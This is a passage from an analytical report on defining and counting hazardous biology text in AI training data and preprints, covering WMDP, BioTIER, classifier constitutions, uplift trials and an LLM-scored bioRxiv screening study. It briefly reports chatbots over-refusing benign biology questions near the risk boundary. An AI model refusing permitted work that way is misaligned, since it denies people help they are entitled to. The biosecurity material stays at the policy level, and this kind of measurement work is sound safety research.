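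The result also depends on what the analyst uses as examples of irrelevant text. Li and colleagues found that unlearning worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, so they used Wikipedia articles as retain text and released the biology retain papers for others to try. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also pairs the WMDP forget papers with Wikipedia text for unlearning. This pairing may work well for that purpose, but a classifier trained on it could learn to flag any biology paper.

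The biology retain papers are a better contrast, because the classifier then has to separate some kinds of biology from others. But the team's keyword exclusion probably removed many of the most useful training examples. If "viral vector" was one of the keywords, the retain corpus would contain no harmless papers on viral vectors, and the classifier could separate the two collections by learning that phrase. It would then do well on held-out papers from the same collections but flag ordinary gene therapy research in a real corpus.

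The forget papers make up 27% of the 90,813 papers only because of how many papers the team chose to include in each collection, so this share can't be used to estimate prevalence either.

### How mixed the forget corpus is

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) of NAVER AI Lab classified individual sentences in the forget corpus as hazardous or not, rather than treating the whole corpus as hazardous. They needed this distinction for "token inoculation", a method that keeps hazardous knowledge in a model but teaches it to refuse hazardous questions. During training, they placed a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then taught the model to give hazardous answers when the marker was present and to refuse when it was absent.

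They began with two lists of keywords. One has 20 patterns for laboratory manipulation, including common terms such as "plasmid" and "clone" as well as "select agent" and "bioweapon". The other has 13 patterns for clinical medicine and epidemiology, such as "patient", "risk factor" and "questionnaire". From the forget corpus, they sampled 1,000 sentences that matched only the first list and 1,000 that matched only the second. A general-purpose language encoder converted each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

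If *m* is the average vector of the manipulation sentences and *c* the average of the clinical ones, the hazard axis is *a* = (*m* − *c*) / |*m* − *c*|. The hazard score of a sentence with vector *s* is the cosine of the angle between *s* and *a*, or (*s* · *a*) / |*s*|. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means the sentence reads more like laboratory manipulation than clinical medicine. Sentences that score above a threshold get the marker.

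| Threshold on the hazard score | Share of forget-corpus sentences marked |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.15 | 40.5% |
| 0.05 | 64.5% |
| −0.10 | 86% |

The share more than triples as the threshold moves by 0.35 on a scale 2 units long, which shows that the corpus contains a wide mixture of laboratory and clinical writing, with no obvious break between them in these four figures. The figures do not establish what share of the corpus is hazardous. Lee and colleagues describe what they marked at the highest threshold as hazardous manipulation content, but acknowledge that the score is a keyword-based heuristic that depends on how closely a sentence's wording resembles the lists. Many of the manipulation keywords are standard in molecular biology, so a harmless sentence about cloning a gene could score high, while a dangerous one in clinical language could score low.

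The team judged thresholds by how well the trained model behaved. The best balance of safety and usefulness came from marking 40.5% of sentences when the model took multiple-choice tests, and about 64.5% when it had to write its own answers. Neither threshold settles how much of the corpus is hazardous, because that amount cannot depend on the format of a later test.

The team reproduces one paper from the forget corpus, about inherited immune disorders that make infection with Epstein-Barr virus more severe. This virus infects about 95% of people, usually without symptoms, and is not a select agent. At a threshold of 0.15, the method marks 7 of the paper's 18 sentences, including one that explains which immune cells control the infection. Neither that sentence nor the paper has any evident connection to weapons. We can't judge from one example how common such papers are, but it does show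 that inclusion in the forget corpus is weak evidence of hazard.

These percentages are shares of sentences, so they don't show what share of documents would count. If one marked sentence were enough, nearly every document would probably count. If each sentence independently had a 40.5% chance of being marked, an 18-sentence document would have at least one marked sentence more than 99.9% of the time. Sentences in the same document are not independent, so the true share would be lower. If more than half the sentences had to be marked, the Epstein-Barr paper would not count. It is also unclear whether the percentages describe the whole forget corpus or only the 5,000 papers the team sampled for training.

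The benchmark's questions also vary in severity. Lee and colleagues used three language models to assess whether the correct answer to each question contained practical detail, such as procedures or quantities, that could contribute to producing or enhancing a biological hazard. All three models flagged 77 questions, at least two flagged 142, and at least one flagged 297, or about 6%, 11% and 23% of the 1,273 questions in the current version. These assessments did not come from biosecurity experts. Although "could contribute" is a loose standard, more than three quarters of the questions were not flagged by any model.

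### The value of a shared set

The forget corpus is useful mainly because many researchers use it. O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist terms from it, and Chen and colleagues used WMDP to create labels for testing their classifiers. When two teams use the same papers as examples, differences in their results are less likely to come from disagreement about what is hazardous, though they may still come from the teams' choice of irrelevant text or threshold.

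Specialists wrote and screened the WMDP questions, and Li and colleagues published the benchmark at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading peer-reviewed venue. Because the specialists removed sensitive questions, researchers can discuss the benchmark openly, publish the filters they build from it and show examples of the filters' mistakes. A definition based on the most dangerous documents would be harder to check, because researchers could not safely release the examples.

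A broad definition may also suit a developer who wants to remove text from training data. Without the surrounding knowledge, a person may find it harder to use or reconstruct the hazardous part, and the same could be true of a model. The developer may therefore accept flagging some harmless virology papers. That error is more serious in a prevalence estimate, because readers are likely to take the figure as the amount of dangerous text.

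Studies that use the same benchmark also share its mistakes. Li and colleagues say that WMDP is static and cannot account for new threats. A fixed collection of papers has the same limitation, so a document about a hazardous technique invented after 2024 may not resemble anything in it.

The forget corpus includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, so a model's score on WMDP-Bio is not an independent check on a filter built from that corpus. A filter that removes documents like those papers will probably remove many of the answers, so a lower score mainly confirms that the filter removed what it was built to remove. The score is also imprecise. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy. For a more reliable test, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868 of the 1,273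 questions.

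## Narrow criteria based on what would help an attacker

Resemblance to the WMDP papers is weak evidence that a text would help an attacker. Some researchers and companies instead ask whether a piece of information would help someone cause serious harm. That is probably what most people want to know when they ask how much of a corpus is dangerous, but it is much harder to judge than resemblance because the answer depends on who is reading and what they already have.

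### The parts of the criterion

Uplift is a difference between two probabilities. Suppose a reader *r* already has information *B*. The uplift from a document *d* is

*U*(*d*; *r*, *B*) = *P*ᵣ(success | *B* and *d*) − *P*ᵣ(success | *B*)

where "success" means causing harm of at least a stated severity. A document counts as relevant if *U* exceeds a chosen minimum. To apply the test, an analyst has to decide how severe the harm must be, who the reader is and what the reader could find without the document. Nobody can measure *U* for a single document, so the analyst also needs a visible sign of it, which is usually how specific the guidance is.

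Definitions differ a lot in how severe a harm must be to count. The classifier prompt in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* covers deliberate panic, sabotage and contamination as well as disease and death. BioTIER's narrowest set covers only catastrophic risks. A text about contaminating food at one restaurant could count under the prompt but fall well short of the standard for that set.

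*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper on blocking harmful exchanges with chatbots, sets a demanding standard for specificity. Under this standard, a model gives non-experts significant uplift only if it reliably provides accurate information, helps with the vast majority of their questions, and gives highly detailed, correct answers. A document can be detailed and correct, but it can't answer follow-up questions, and few documents cover most of a complex process. Accuracy is also hard to check. Detailed instructions that don't work give no uplift, but an assessor may be unable to tell whether they work without specialist knowledge or an experiment that nobody should run. Even when grading a model's answers, the team found that scoring rubrics sometimes failed to separate general information from specific, actionable content.

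The assumed reader matters just as much. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines a novice as someone with less than undergraduate knowledge of biology and only basic equipment at home. The novices in the largest laboratory trial so far were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, and they worked in a fully equipped laboratory. A technical paper might help the trial's novices but be useless to the framework's. Chan and colleagues argue that evaluators should report uplift separately for different groups. They note that a state programme may gain relatively little because it already has experts, but that a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for a person working alone.

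### Four existing wordings

BioTIER consists of 542 questions that a user might ask a chatbot. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote them for SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and each question passed three rounds of expert review. Marshall and colleagues divide the questions into three sets.

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 questions) covers narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as ways to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get around the screening of DNA orders. The team recommends that developers remove this material from training data and that models refuse to provide it to general users.
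- Biomedical DURC (149 questions) covers detailed but more general methods, including virus engineering and techniques for measuring pathogens. The team would give verified scientists access to it.
- Related Biology (144 questions) covers material that models should always provide. It includes ordinary biology and "close-to-boundary" topics, meaning high-level or commonly known information about risky subjects.

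Catastrophe Avoidance is the narrow definition here. The team calls it a "minute proportion" of biomedical and related operational knowledge, but the diagram illustrating this is conceptual and not based on a document count.

The Biomedical DURC set differs from DURC as US policy defines it and should not be used as a substitute. It includes templates for biosafety paperwork, which no DURC policy lists as an outcome of concern. Some outcomes that the policies do list, such as changing the hosts a pathogen can infect, appear under Catastrophe Avoidance instead.

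BioTIER also shows that a regulated agent's name is a poor guide to severity. Only 82 of the 249 Catastrophe Avoidance questions (33%) have a tag for agents on the US or Australia Group lists, compared with 92 of the 149 Biomedical DURC questions (62%). All nine questions on "medium-impact" agricultural pathogens have the tag, but none of the eleven on "high-impact" ones do. These shares can't be applied to real documents, because the specialists deliberately left agents out of some questions so that models could not rely on keywords. But the specialists clearly did not treat the official lists as a ranking of danger.

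Anthropic's definition is a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to restrict and what to allow. A language model writes examples that follow the rules, and a classifier learns from them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues' published constitution covers chemical weapons, so a study of biological text could borrow its structure but would need new content. The constitution restricts conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and help with evading controls on Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. Like the DURC policies, it combines a list of agents with a list of activities, but it omits the final step, in which an expert judges the consequences.

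The second half of the constitution lists harmless material, such as school chemistry, laboratory safety and very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. The team found that refining this list reduced false positives. Most policies and benchmarks describe what counts in much more detail than what does not, and a definition for documents could usefully include a similar list. Some cases are still hard to separate. For example, the constitution lists information on how to access chemical laboratories as harmful, but accessing a college laboratory as harmless.

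The prompt in *Segment-Level Coherence* is much shorter. A conversation meets its criteria if it gives actionable guidance, links biological agents to deliberate harm, or would enable real harm despite a hypothetical or academic framing. Read literally, the second criterion covers any history of a biological attack, but the exemption for historical material would exclude it. The prompt does not specify which rule takes precedence. A language model judge may usually resolve the conflict sensibly, but two models could resolve it differently. A web corpus probably contains far more accounts of past attacks than instructions for new ones, so the number of documents counted could depend mainly on which rule the judge applies.

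*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for biological data such as genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. The levels are based on what an AI system could reasonably be expected to learn from the data.

| Level | What the data could teach an AI system |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below; most biological data, with no restrictions |
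| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and related organisms) |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and environmental stability, in virus families likely to be able to cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect humans |
| BDL-4 | How variants become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics |

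This definition concerns data that helps a model rather than a human reader, which makes uplift easier to test. Developers can train a model with and without a type of data and compare the results. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two such cases. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, was poor at predicting the fitness of human viruses after its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. When some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, it got better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity.

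These experiments support treating viral data as important, but they do not test the boundaries between the five levels. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary. They assume that measurements of what a virus does are especially valuable for training, though they acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. The levels also apply only to viruses, so data on the anthrax bacterium or botulinum toxin would fall into BDL-0 along with data on yeast.

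### Moving from requests to documents

BioTIER, the constitution and the classifier prompt all concern exchanges between a user and a model. A user's request often reveals their purpose or level of skill. But a document may have thousands of readers with different purposes, who may use it in ways its author did not intend. An analyst therefore has to either ignore intent or assume a typical reader.

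One way to adapt BioTIER would be to count a document if it gives a substantive answer to at least one Catastrophe Avoidance question. Marshall and colleagues already use language models to check whether a chatbot's answer contains the specific substance the user asked for, and the same check could work on a web page. The count would depend on the list of questions, since adding questions could raise it but never lower it. Some BioTIER questions ask for help with the user's own experiment, which no existing document could answer directly. The check does not test whether an answer is accurate or complete, so Marshall and colleagues treat a model's answers as an upper bound on access to information and do not claim to measure uplift.

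The benchmark's ratings would also need to change before they could be used on documents. Language models scored each question for detail, practicality and the skill it implied. A short, vague question can call for a dangerous answer. One of the published Catastrophe Avoidance examples scores low for both detail and skill, while a published question about ordinary molecular biology scores high for detail. Ratings for documents would have to describe the guidance in the text, and could count detail only in combination with severity.

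Mistakes near the boundary would probably be common. When Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, those that refused more of the risky questions also tended to refuse more of the benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions in the two riskier sets but answered only 76.3% of those in Related Biology. Its unnecessary refusals clustered in topics close to the boundary. In a corpus, overviews and policy essays on such topics probably far outnumber documents with dangerous guidance, so the base-rate problem would be severe.

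A scientific paper might describe an experiment in general terms and put its measurements in a separate data file. Under the Biosecurity Data Levels, the file could be BDL-4 while the prose was BDL-0. Most text corpora would include only the prose, so a count of documents based on these levels would miss most of the data the levels were meant to control.

### Documents that are already public

When an analyst applies the uplift formula strictly to a public web crawl, the prevalence is zero whatever the corpus contains. If *B* includes everything on the public web, it already includes every document in the crawl, so adding *d* to *B* changes nothing and *U* is zero for every document.

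Few definitions address this problem. BioTIER exempts commonly known information, and Anthropic's constitution exempts very basic information, but neither exemption depends on what else is available. Bloomfield and colleagues largely avoid the issue by proposing controls only on newly created data, before it becomes generally available to AI developers. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly would then greatly benefit public health.

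The usual reply to the strict test is that people may not find or understand a document even if it is public. They have limited time and may not know which terms to search for. A model trained on the document can return its content in response to a plain question, explain the difficult parts and combine it with other sources. On this view, *B* should contain only what the reader would realistically find, or the test should compare a model trained with the document to one trained without it. Filtering experiments such as Anthropic's make this comparison between models for large groups of documents.

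I find this reply convincing as an objection to a prevalence of zero, but it does not justify testing documents one at a time. If five pages contain the same useful detail, a model trained without one of them would still learn it from the other four, so each page adds almost no uplift. Removing all five could make a difference. To reflect this in the count, an analyst has to include every document that contains the detail, regardless of what each one adds.

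### Documents that are harmless on their own

Documents can also be harmless separately and useful together. Sharma, Tong and colleagues provide a simple model that shows how. A process has *N* steps, all of which must succeed. With detailed help, a non-expert completes each step with probability 0.95, and with little or no help the probability is 0.05. If documents provide detailed help with *k* of the steps, the chance of completing the process is

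*P*(*k*) = 0.95ᵏ × 0.05ᴺ⁻ᵏ

In a hypothetical process with ten steps, each explained by a different document, a reader with none of the documents has about a one in ten trillion chance of success. The first document makes success 19 times as likely, but the chance is still only about two in a trillion. With nine documents it is 3.2%, and the tenth raises it to 60%. Any of the ten could be the first or the last a reader obtains, so the same document can add almost nothing to one reader's chance and 57 percentage points to another's.

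The model is presented as an illustration, with acknowledged simplifications: real steps differ in difficulty and depend on one another, and people can recover from mistakes by asking further questions. The calculation also assumes that text can raise the chance of success at every step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that this assumption is wrong for biological weapons. It finds large uplift from AI in the stages that depend on information, but low and uncertain uplift across the whole chain, because physical work and tacit knowledge limit what people can do. If explaining a step raised its chance of success only from 5% to 10%, a reader with ten good documents would still have almost no chance of completing the whole chain.

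A prevalence figure depends on classifying each document separately, so it cannot represent combinations of documents. The practical choice is to count documents that give specific guidance on any step of a severely harmful process, including some that would be useless alone. This criterion may also cover general laboratory manuals, which an attacker would need as much as anything else, unless the analyst limits the relevant steps to those with few legitimate uses.

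### Evidence from laboratory trials

An uplift definition assumes that information changes what people can do. By early 2025 there was strong evidence that models had the information. According to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was less clear whether that would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes gains in knowledge from "real uplift", in which a naive person becomes able to perform a complex technical task competently.

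*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of real uplift so far. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

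Other results were more favourable to the models. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and its members got further at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a pooled analysis planned after the fact, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a somewhat lower chance of success to more than double the chance.

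So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. It also left out acquiring materials, provided a working laboratory and treated the tasks separately, so success would not have shown that anyone could complete a real project. The models it tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

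The trial is also limited as evidence about documents because both groups could use the web, so it measured only what a model added to public text. Five people completed the core tasks using public material, but nobody knows how many would have done so with less of it. The comparison does bear on the claim that models make text easier to find and combine. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they requested the correct materials about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a text corpus would omit most of what a video demonstration shows, however carefully an analyst defined the relevant documents.

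Tasks done on a computer give a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Chan and colleagues caution against directly comparing estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, because the studies measure different abilities. Still, the difference suggests that a definition based on information will overstate practical uplift when the physical work is the difficult part.

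Even a large gain in the laboratory would not translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an expert guess, but a definition based on uplift needs some such estimate to connect what someone could learn from a text with how severe the resulting harm might be.

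### Eight kinds of document under four definitions

The table below illustrates the author's judgements about typical documents and is not based on a count. The agent column shows whether the text names an agent on the current US list. The DURC column uses the 2012 policy and counts only reports of qualifying research. The WMDP column shows how a classifier trained to separate the forget corpus from general biology papers would be expected to label the text. The uplift column shows whether the text gives specific guidance on a Catastrophe Avoidance topic, even if that guidance is already public. The last row counts only under the uplift definition, so a narrow definition can include documents that broader ones miss.

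| Document | Names a select agent | Reports DURC | Resembles WMDP papers | Gives actionable uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report on an Ebola outbreak | Yes | No | Unlikely | No |
| Encyclopedia entry on the anthrax bacterium | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Clinical trial of botulinum toxin for a muscle disorder | Yes | No | Unlikely | No |
| Policy essay on bioterrorism | Usually | No | Possibly | No |
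| General virology methods paper using a harmless virus | No | No | Likely | No |
| Review of viral vectors for gene therapy | No | No | Likely | No |
| Paper with full methods for making a listed virus more transmissible | Yes | Yes, if experts judge the risk serious | Likely | Yes |
| Web page with practical advice on evading pathogen controls, naming no agent | No | No | Unlikely | Yes |

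## Counts in the scientific literature under several definitions

Few people have published counts from applying any of these definitions to a large set of scientific papers. Sharma and colleagues describe their May 2026 study of bioRxiv as the first systematic analysis of dual-use research of concern on open preprint servers. They applied several definitions to the same papers, so the counts are easy to compare. Journals and research funders have also reported how often their reviewers found concerns, and their figures are much lower.

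### Two stages of screening

Sharma and colleagues collected 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025. In the first stage, a program searched each title and abstract for terms on a list and found at least one in 2,361 papers (4.5%). They describe the terms as agent names, technical protocols and policy terms, but the list they published contains only pathogens, toxins and chemicals, so in practice the first stage counts papers that name a listed agent.

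The list is broader than the select agent regulations in some places and narrower in others. It includes the viruses that cause Covid-19, Zika and chikungunya, and whole genera such as *Enterovirus*, so a paper on hand, foot and mouth disease could match. It also includes tetrodotoxin, which neuroscientists routinely use to block nerve signals, and neuroscience is one of bioRxiv's largest subjects. The list includes the chemical weapon VX, and a simple search for those two letters could pick up cystic fibrosis drugs whose development codes begin with them. It omits the three *Brucella* species, which were still select agents when the 2024 papers appeared.

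In the second stage, GPT-4.1 scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches against 17 criteria. Nine concern DURC and three concern PEPP. The team devised the other five, called governance criteria, to identify practical detail: precise quantities, culture and production methods, details relevant to weaponization, modification details, and synthesis or acquisition routes. These five come closest to an uplift definition, although nobody has validated them against an outside standard. GPT-4.1 scored each criterion from 0 to 5 in three runs, with the criteria in a different order each time. The team flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

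An abstract can score 3 without reporting a worrying result, because the scoring guide accepts "clear contextual evidence", such as an animal model that suggests a test of airborne spread. One prompt includes a worked example about a paper that compared how bird flu viruses from people, cattle and a mountain lion spread between hamsters. In the example, the paper scores 3 for deliberate enhancement on the grounds that differences in transmission imply "adaptation potential". Comparing existing viruses does not enhance them, so a model that follows the example will flag papers that the 2024 policy would not have treated as PEPP research.

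The study also joins its criteria with "or", while Category 2 of the 2024 policy used "and". A high score for the pathogen alone is enough, so an ordinary paper on how a pandemic virus enters cells could count as PEPP. This may be why more papers met a PEPP criterion than a DURC criterion, even though few laboratories work on enhanced pandemic pathogens.

### From 1,000 papers to the whole collection

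The team flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers based on GPT-4.1's scores. Multiplying the flagged fraction by 2,361/52,713, the fraction that passed the first stage, gives an estimate of the share of the whole collection that would be flagged.

| Definition | Papers among the 1,000 | Estimated papers in the collection | Share of 52,713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a listed agent | 1,000 | 2,361 (counted) | 4.48% |
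| Any of the 17 criteria | 232 | 548 | 1.04% |
| Any PEPP criterion | 142 | 335 | 0.64% |
| Any DURC criterion | 114 | 269 | 0.51% |
| Both DURC and PEPP | 56 | 132 | 0.25% |
| Any governance criterion | 53 | 125 | 0.24% |
| All three groups | 13 | 31 | 0.06% |

The first figure in the last column is about 77 times the last one, for the same papers and the same software.

These estimates assume that the 1,000 most recent papers are typical of all 2,361, which may not be true. Research topics follow outbreaks, so a fall in Covid-19 papers or a rise in bird flu papers during the two years would change the mix. The smallest counts would be imprecise even with a random sample. For example, a count of 13 papers in 1,000 would be compatible with a share of the collection from about 0.03% to 0.10%.

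The estimates also assume that none of the 50,352 papers that did not match the list would have met any of the criteria. If 1% of them met a criterion, that would add about 504 papers and nearly double the overall share, from 1.04% to 2.0%.

The three groups of criteria overlap only partly. Sharma and colleagues report that 17 papers met both PEPP and governance criteria. Together with the other totals, this means that 82 papers met only PEPP criteria, 54 met only DURC criteria and 32 met only governance criteria. Those 32 are 60% of the 53 papers that met a governance criterion. A search for practical detail limited to papers already flagged for DURC or PEPP would therefore miss most of the papers that GPT-4.1 classified as containing it.

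### Checks on the scores

As controls, the team scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that had not matched the list and 500 random papers from arXiv, a preprint server mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. The average score across all 17 criteria was 0.020 for the unmatched bioRxiv papers and 0.001 for the arXiv papers. The matched papers scored far higher, so the judge's scores depend on subject matter.

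The controls are less helpful for checking the counts. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many control papers reached the flagging score of 3, and that number cannot be worked out from the average score. An average of 0.020 across 17 criteria and 500 papers comes to about 170 points. A flagged paper needs at least 3 points on one criterion, so as many as 56 of the 500 could have been flagged. The true number is probably much smaller, but 5 would be enough for the 1% in the example above. Even if none were flagged, a sample of 500 could not rule out a rate of 0.6% among the unmatched papers, which would raise the overall share to 1.6%.

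The team also tested whether the scores differed from random numbers between 0 and 5. The scores differed in every group, but a judge that gave every paper a zero would also have passed this test. The study had no positive control, meaning a set of papers that experts had already identified as DURC, so it does not show how many such papers the judge would miss. It also lacked a harder negative control, meaning papers on dangerous pathogens that experts had read and considered harmless.

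A second judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, gave the matched papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.162 from GPT-4.1. If the difference is real, the same threshold of 3 would probably flag far fewer papers with gpt-oss-120b, but the team reports flag counts only for GPT-4.1. The team also does not specify which model scored the unmatched control papers. The matched papers' average is about ten times the controls' average if gpt-oss-120b scored both groups, and nearly sixty times if GPT-4.1 did.

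The average of 1.162 is hard to reconcile with the team's other results. Sharma and colleagues report that most of GPT-4.1's scores were zero, and their chart shows only a small share of scores at 1 or higher on any criterion. An average above 1 across all 17 criteria would require many more high scores. The average may leave out the zeros, since the model was instructed to list only scores of 1 or more. If so, the two judges may disagree less than the averages suggest. This is a guess, but someone should check it before citing the sixfold gap as a measure of how much the choice of model matters.

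Repeat runs of GPT-4.1 agreed most on the broadest questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance, was 0.80 for enhanced harm potential and 0.78 for whether the paper concerned a pathogen with pandemic potential. It was lowest for two of the governance criteria, synthesis routes (0.33) and weaponization details (0.40). GPT-4.1 was therefore least consistent on the criteria closest to actionable help, which matter most for a narrow definition.

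Part of the reason may be that such details are rare. Suppose two runs each flag 10 papers out of 1,000, and only 4 papers are flagged by both. The runs classify 98.8% of papers the same way, but alpha is only 0.39, because two runs that each flagged 10 papers at random would match almost as often. Prevalence is 1% in both runs even though most of the flagged papers are different. Because the total can be stable while the flagged papers vary this much, using one run to decide which papers to remove from a training corpus would be risky.

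The reliability figures are harder to use because the team's table of definitions and its table of alpha values give different names to most of the nine DURC criteria, not just the fourth. The sixth is altered tissue tropism (a change in which tissues a pathogen infects) in one table and immune evasion in the other. Weaponization is the eighth criterion in the definitions and the ninth in the reliability table, so its alpha is 0.53 if the definitions have the right order and 0.67 if the reliability table does. This should not affect the counts for whole groups of criteria, but readers cannot confidently match a particular kind of research to its reliability.

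### What journals found when people read the manuscripts

Journals had begun looking for this kind of material two decades earlier. In 2003, 32 editors, most of them American, agreed on voluntary guidelines to modify or reject a paper if the potential harm of publishing it outweighed the benefit to society (Rappert, 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) adopted the guidelines for its journals. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted afterwards, only 3 (0.019%) went to additional reviewers for a biosecurity check. Rappert does not say how many of the manuscripts involved select agents, which would have been the closest match to the first stage of the bioRxiv study.

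The Nature Publishing Group found slightly more. Rappert reports that it identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions (0.038%) between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, flagged three proposals for extra security scrutiny by the end of 2006 and two more between 2009 and early 2014. Rappert doesn't give the total number of applications for either period, so the shares cannot be calculated.

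At the rates ASM and the Nature Publishing Group found, reviewers would have picked out between 10 and 20 of the 52,713 bioRxiv papers. Based on GPT-4.1's scores, about 269 have DURC features. An estimated 31 met all three groups of criteria, which is much closer to the reviewers' range, but there is no evidence that reviewers would choose the same papers. If anything, the gap is larger than the ASM figure suggests, because microbiology journals should receive more work on dangerous pathogens than a server for all of biology.

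ASM's more recent process resembles the bioRxiv study, but with people in the second stage. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) reports that a program checks manuscripts for keywords and phrases, including the names of select agents, and people also answer questions about each manuscript. The editor-in-chief reviews anything flagged and may consult a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, but it had published some with accompanying editorials.

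Rejections are rare elsewhere too. Harris (2016), a security researcher at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee that the government had asked NSABB to review only six manuscripts in more than a decade. She knew of two that journals had rejected because editors and authors could not agree on removing sensitive information, and one of these then appeared elsewhere.

The number of rejections is a poor measure of how many hazardous papers exist, because an editor who applied the 2003 guidelines could find a paper dangerous and still publish it if the expected benefit was greater. The number sent for extra review is a better measure, but it depends on whether journals were looking for such papers. In a 2011 survey cited by Harris, only 11 of 127 journal editors had any experience of biosecurity review. In another survey, described in *One Study, Two Paths*, one editor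 had handled dual-use manuscripts but had never heard the term. Only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy on such manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed one in the previous five years.

Rappert gives several other reasons why formal reviews find so little. Reviewers look at one paper at a time and have to separate its contribution from what was already known, and most science advances in small steps. They usually assume research is beneficial, while anyone who raises a risk has to substantiate it. They also have little information about who might misuse a finding or how. Harris adds that the researchers, institutional reviewers and editors who are supposed to identify risky work all have an interest in seeing it go ahead.

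There is also some evidence that scientists deal with concerns before formal review. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed something about their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Rappert notes that the result is not representative, because only 16% of those invited completed the survey. But if even a small fraction of scientists leave out details or decide not to publish, counts of submitted manuscripts will understate how often researchers encounter sensitive results.

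For these reasons, the journals' figures are probably too low to serve as estimates of prevalence, but GPT-4.1's figures may be too high. A model that reads only abstracts, accepts indirect evidence and counts any paper that meets a single criterion could easily flag ten harmless papers for each one that would worry a specialist.

The journals also counted submissions, while bioRxiv contains only papers that passed its own brief screening. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, a 2021 article on dual-use risks, many concerns come to light only when researchers prepare to publish. A preprint can therefore appear before a journal editor can raise any. This would make sensitive material more common on a preprint server than in journals, but neither set of figures shows by how much.

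### What a full text adds

In 2011 NSABB reviewed two papers on making a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. The National Academy of Sciences' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports that the board unanimously recommended against publishing them unless parts of the methods sections were removed. The board objected to specific details but wanted researchers with a legitimate need to have access to them. A judge given only titles and abstracts would have scored the complete and redacted versions the same if the abstracts were unchanged. It could identify the subject as sensitive but could not determine whether the paper contained enough detail to repeat the work.

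Sometimes the sensitive part of a paper is a genetic sequence rather than the prose. Harris describes two 2013 articles on a new type of botulinum toxin, published after the authors agreed to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence. No effective treatment existed, and Rappert reports that the authors planned to withhold the sequence until someone developed an antitoxin. The articles' abstracts would still meet several DURC criteria, but a reader of the full text would notice that the sequence was missing and could take that into account.

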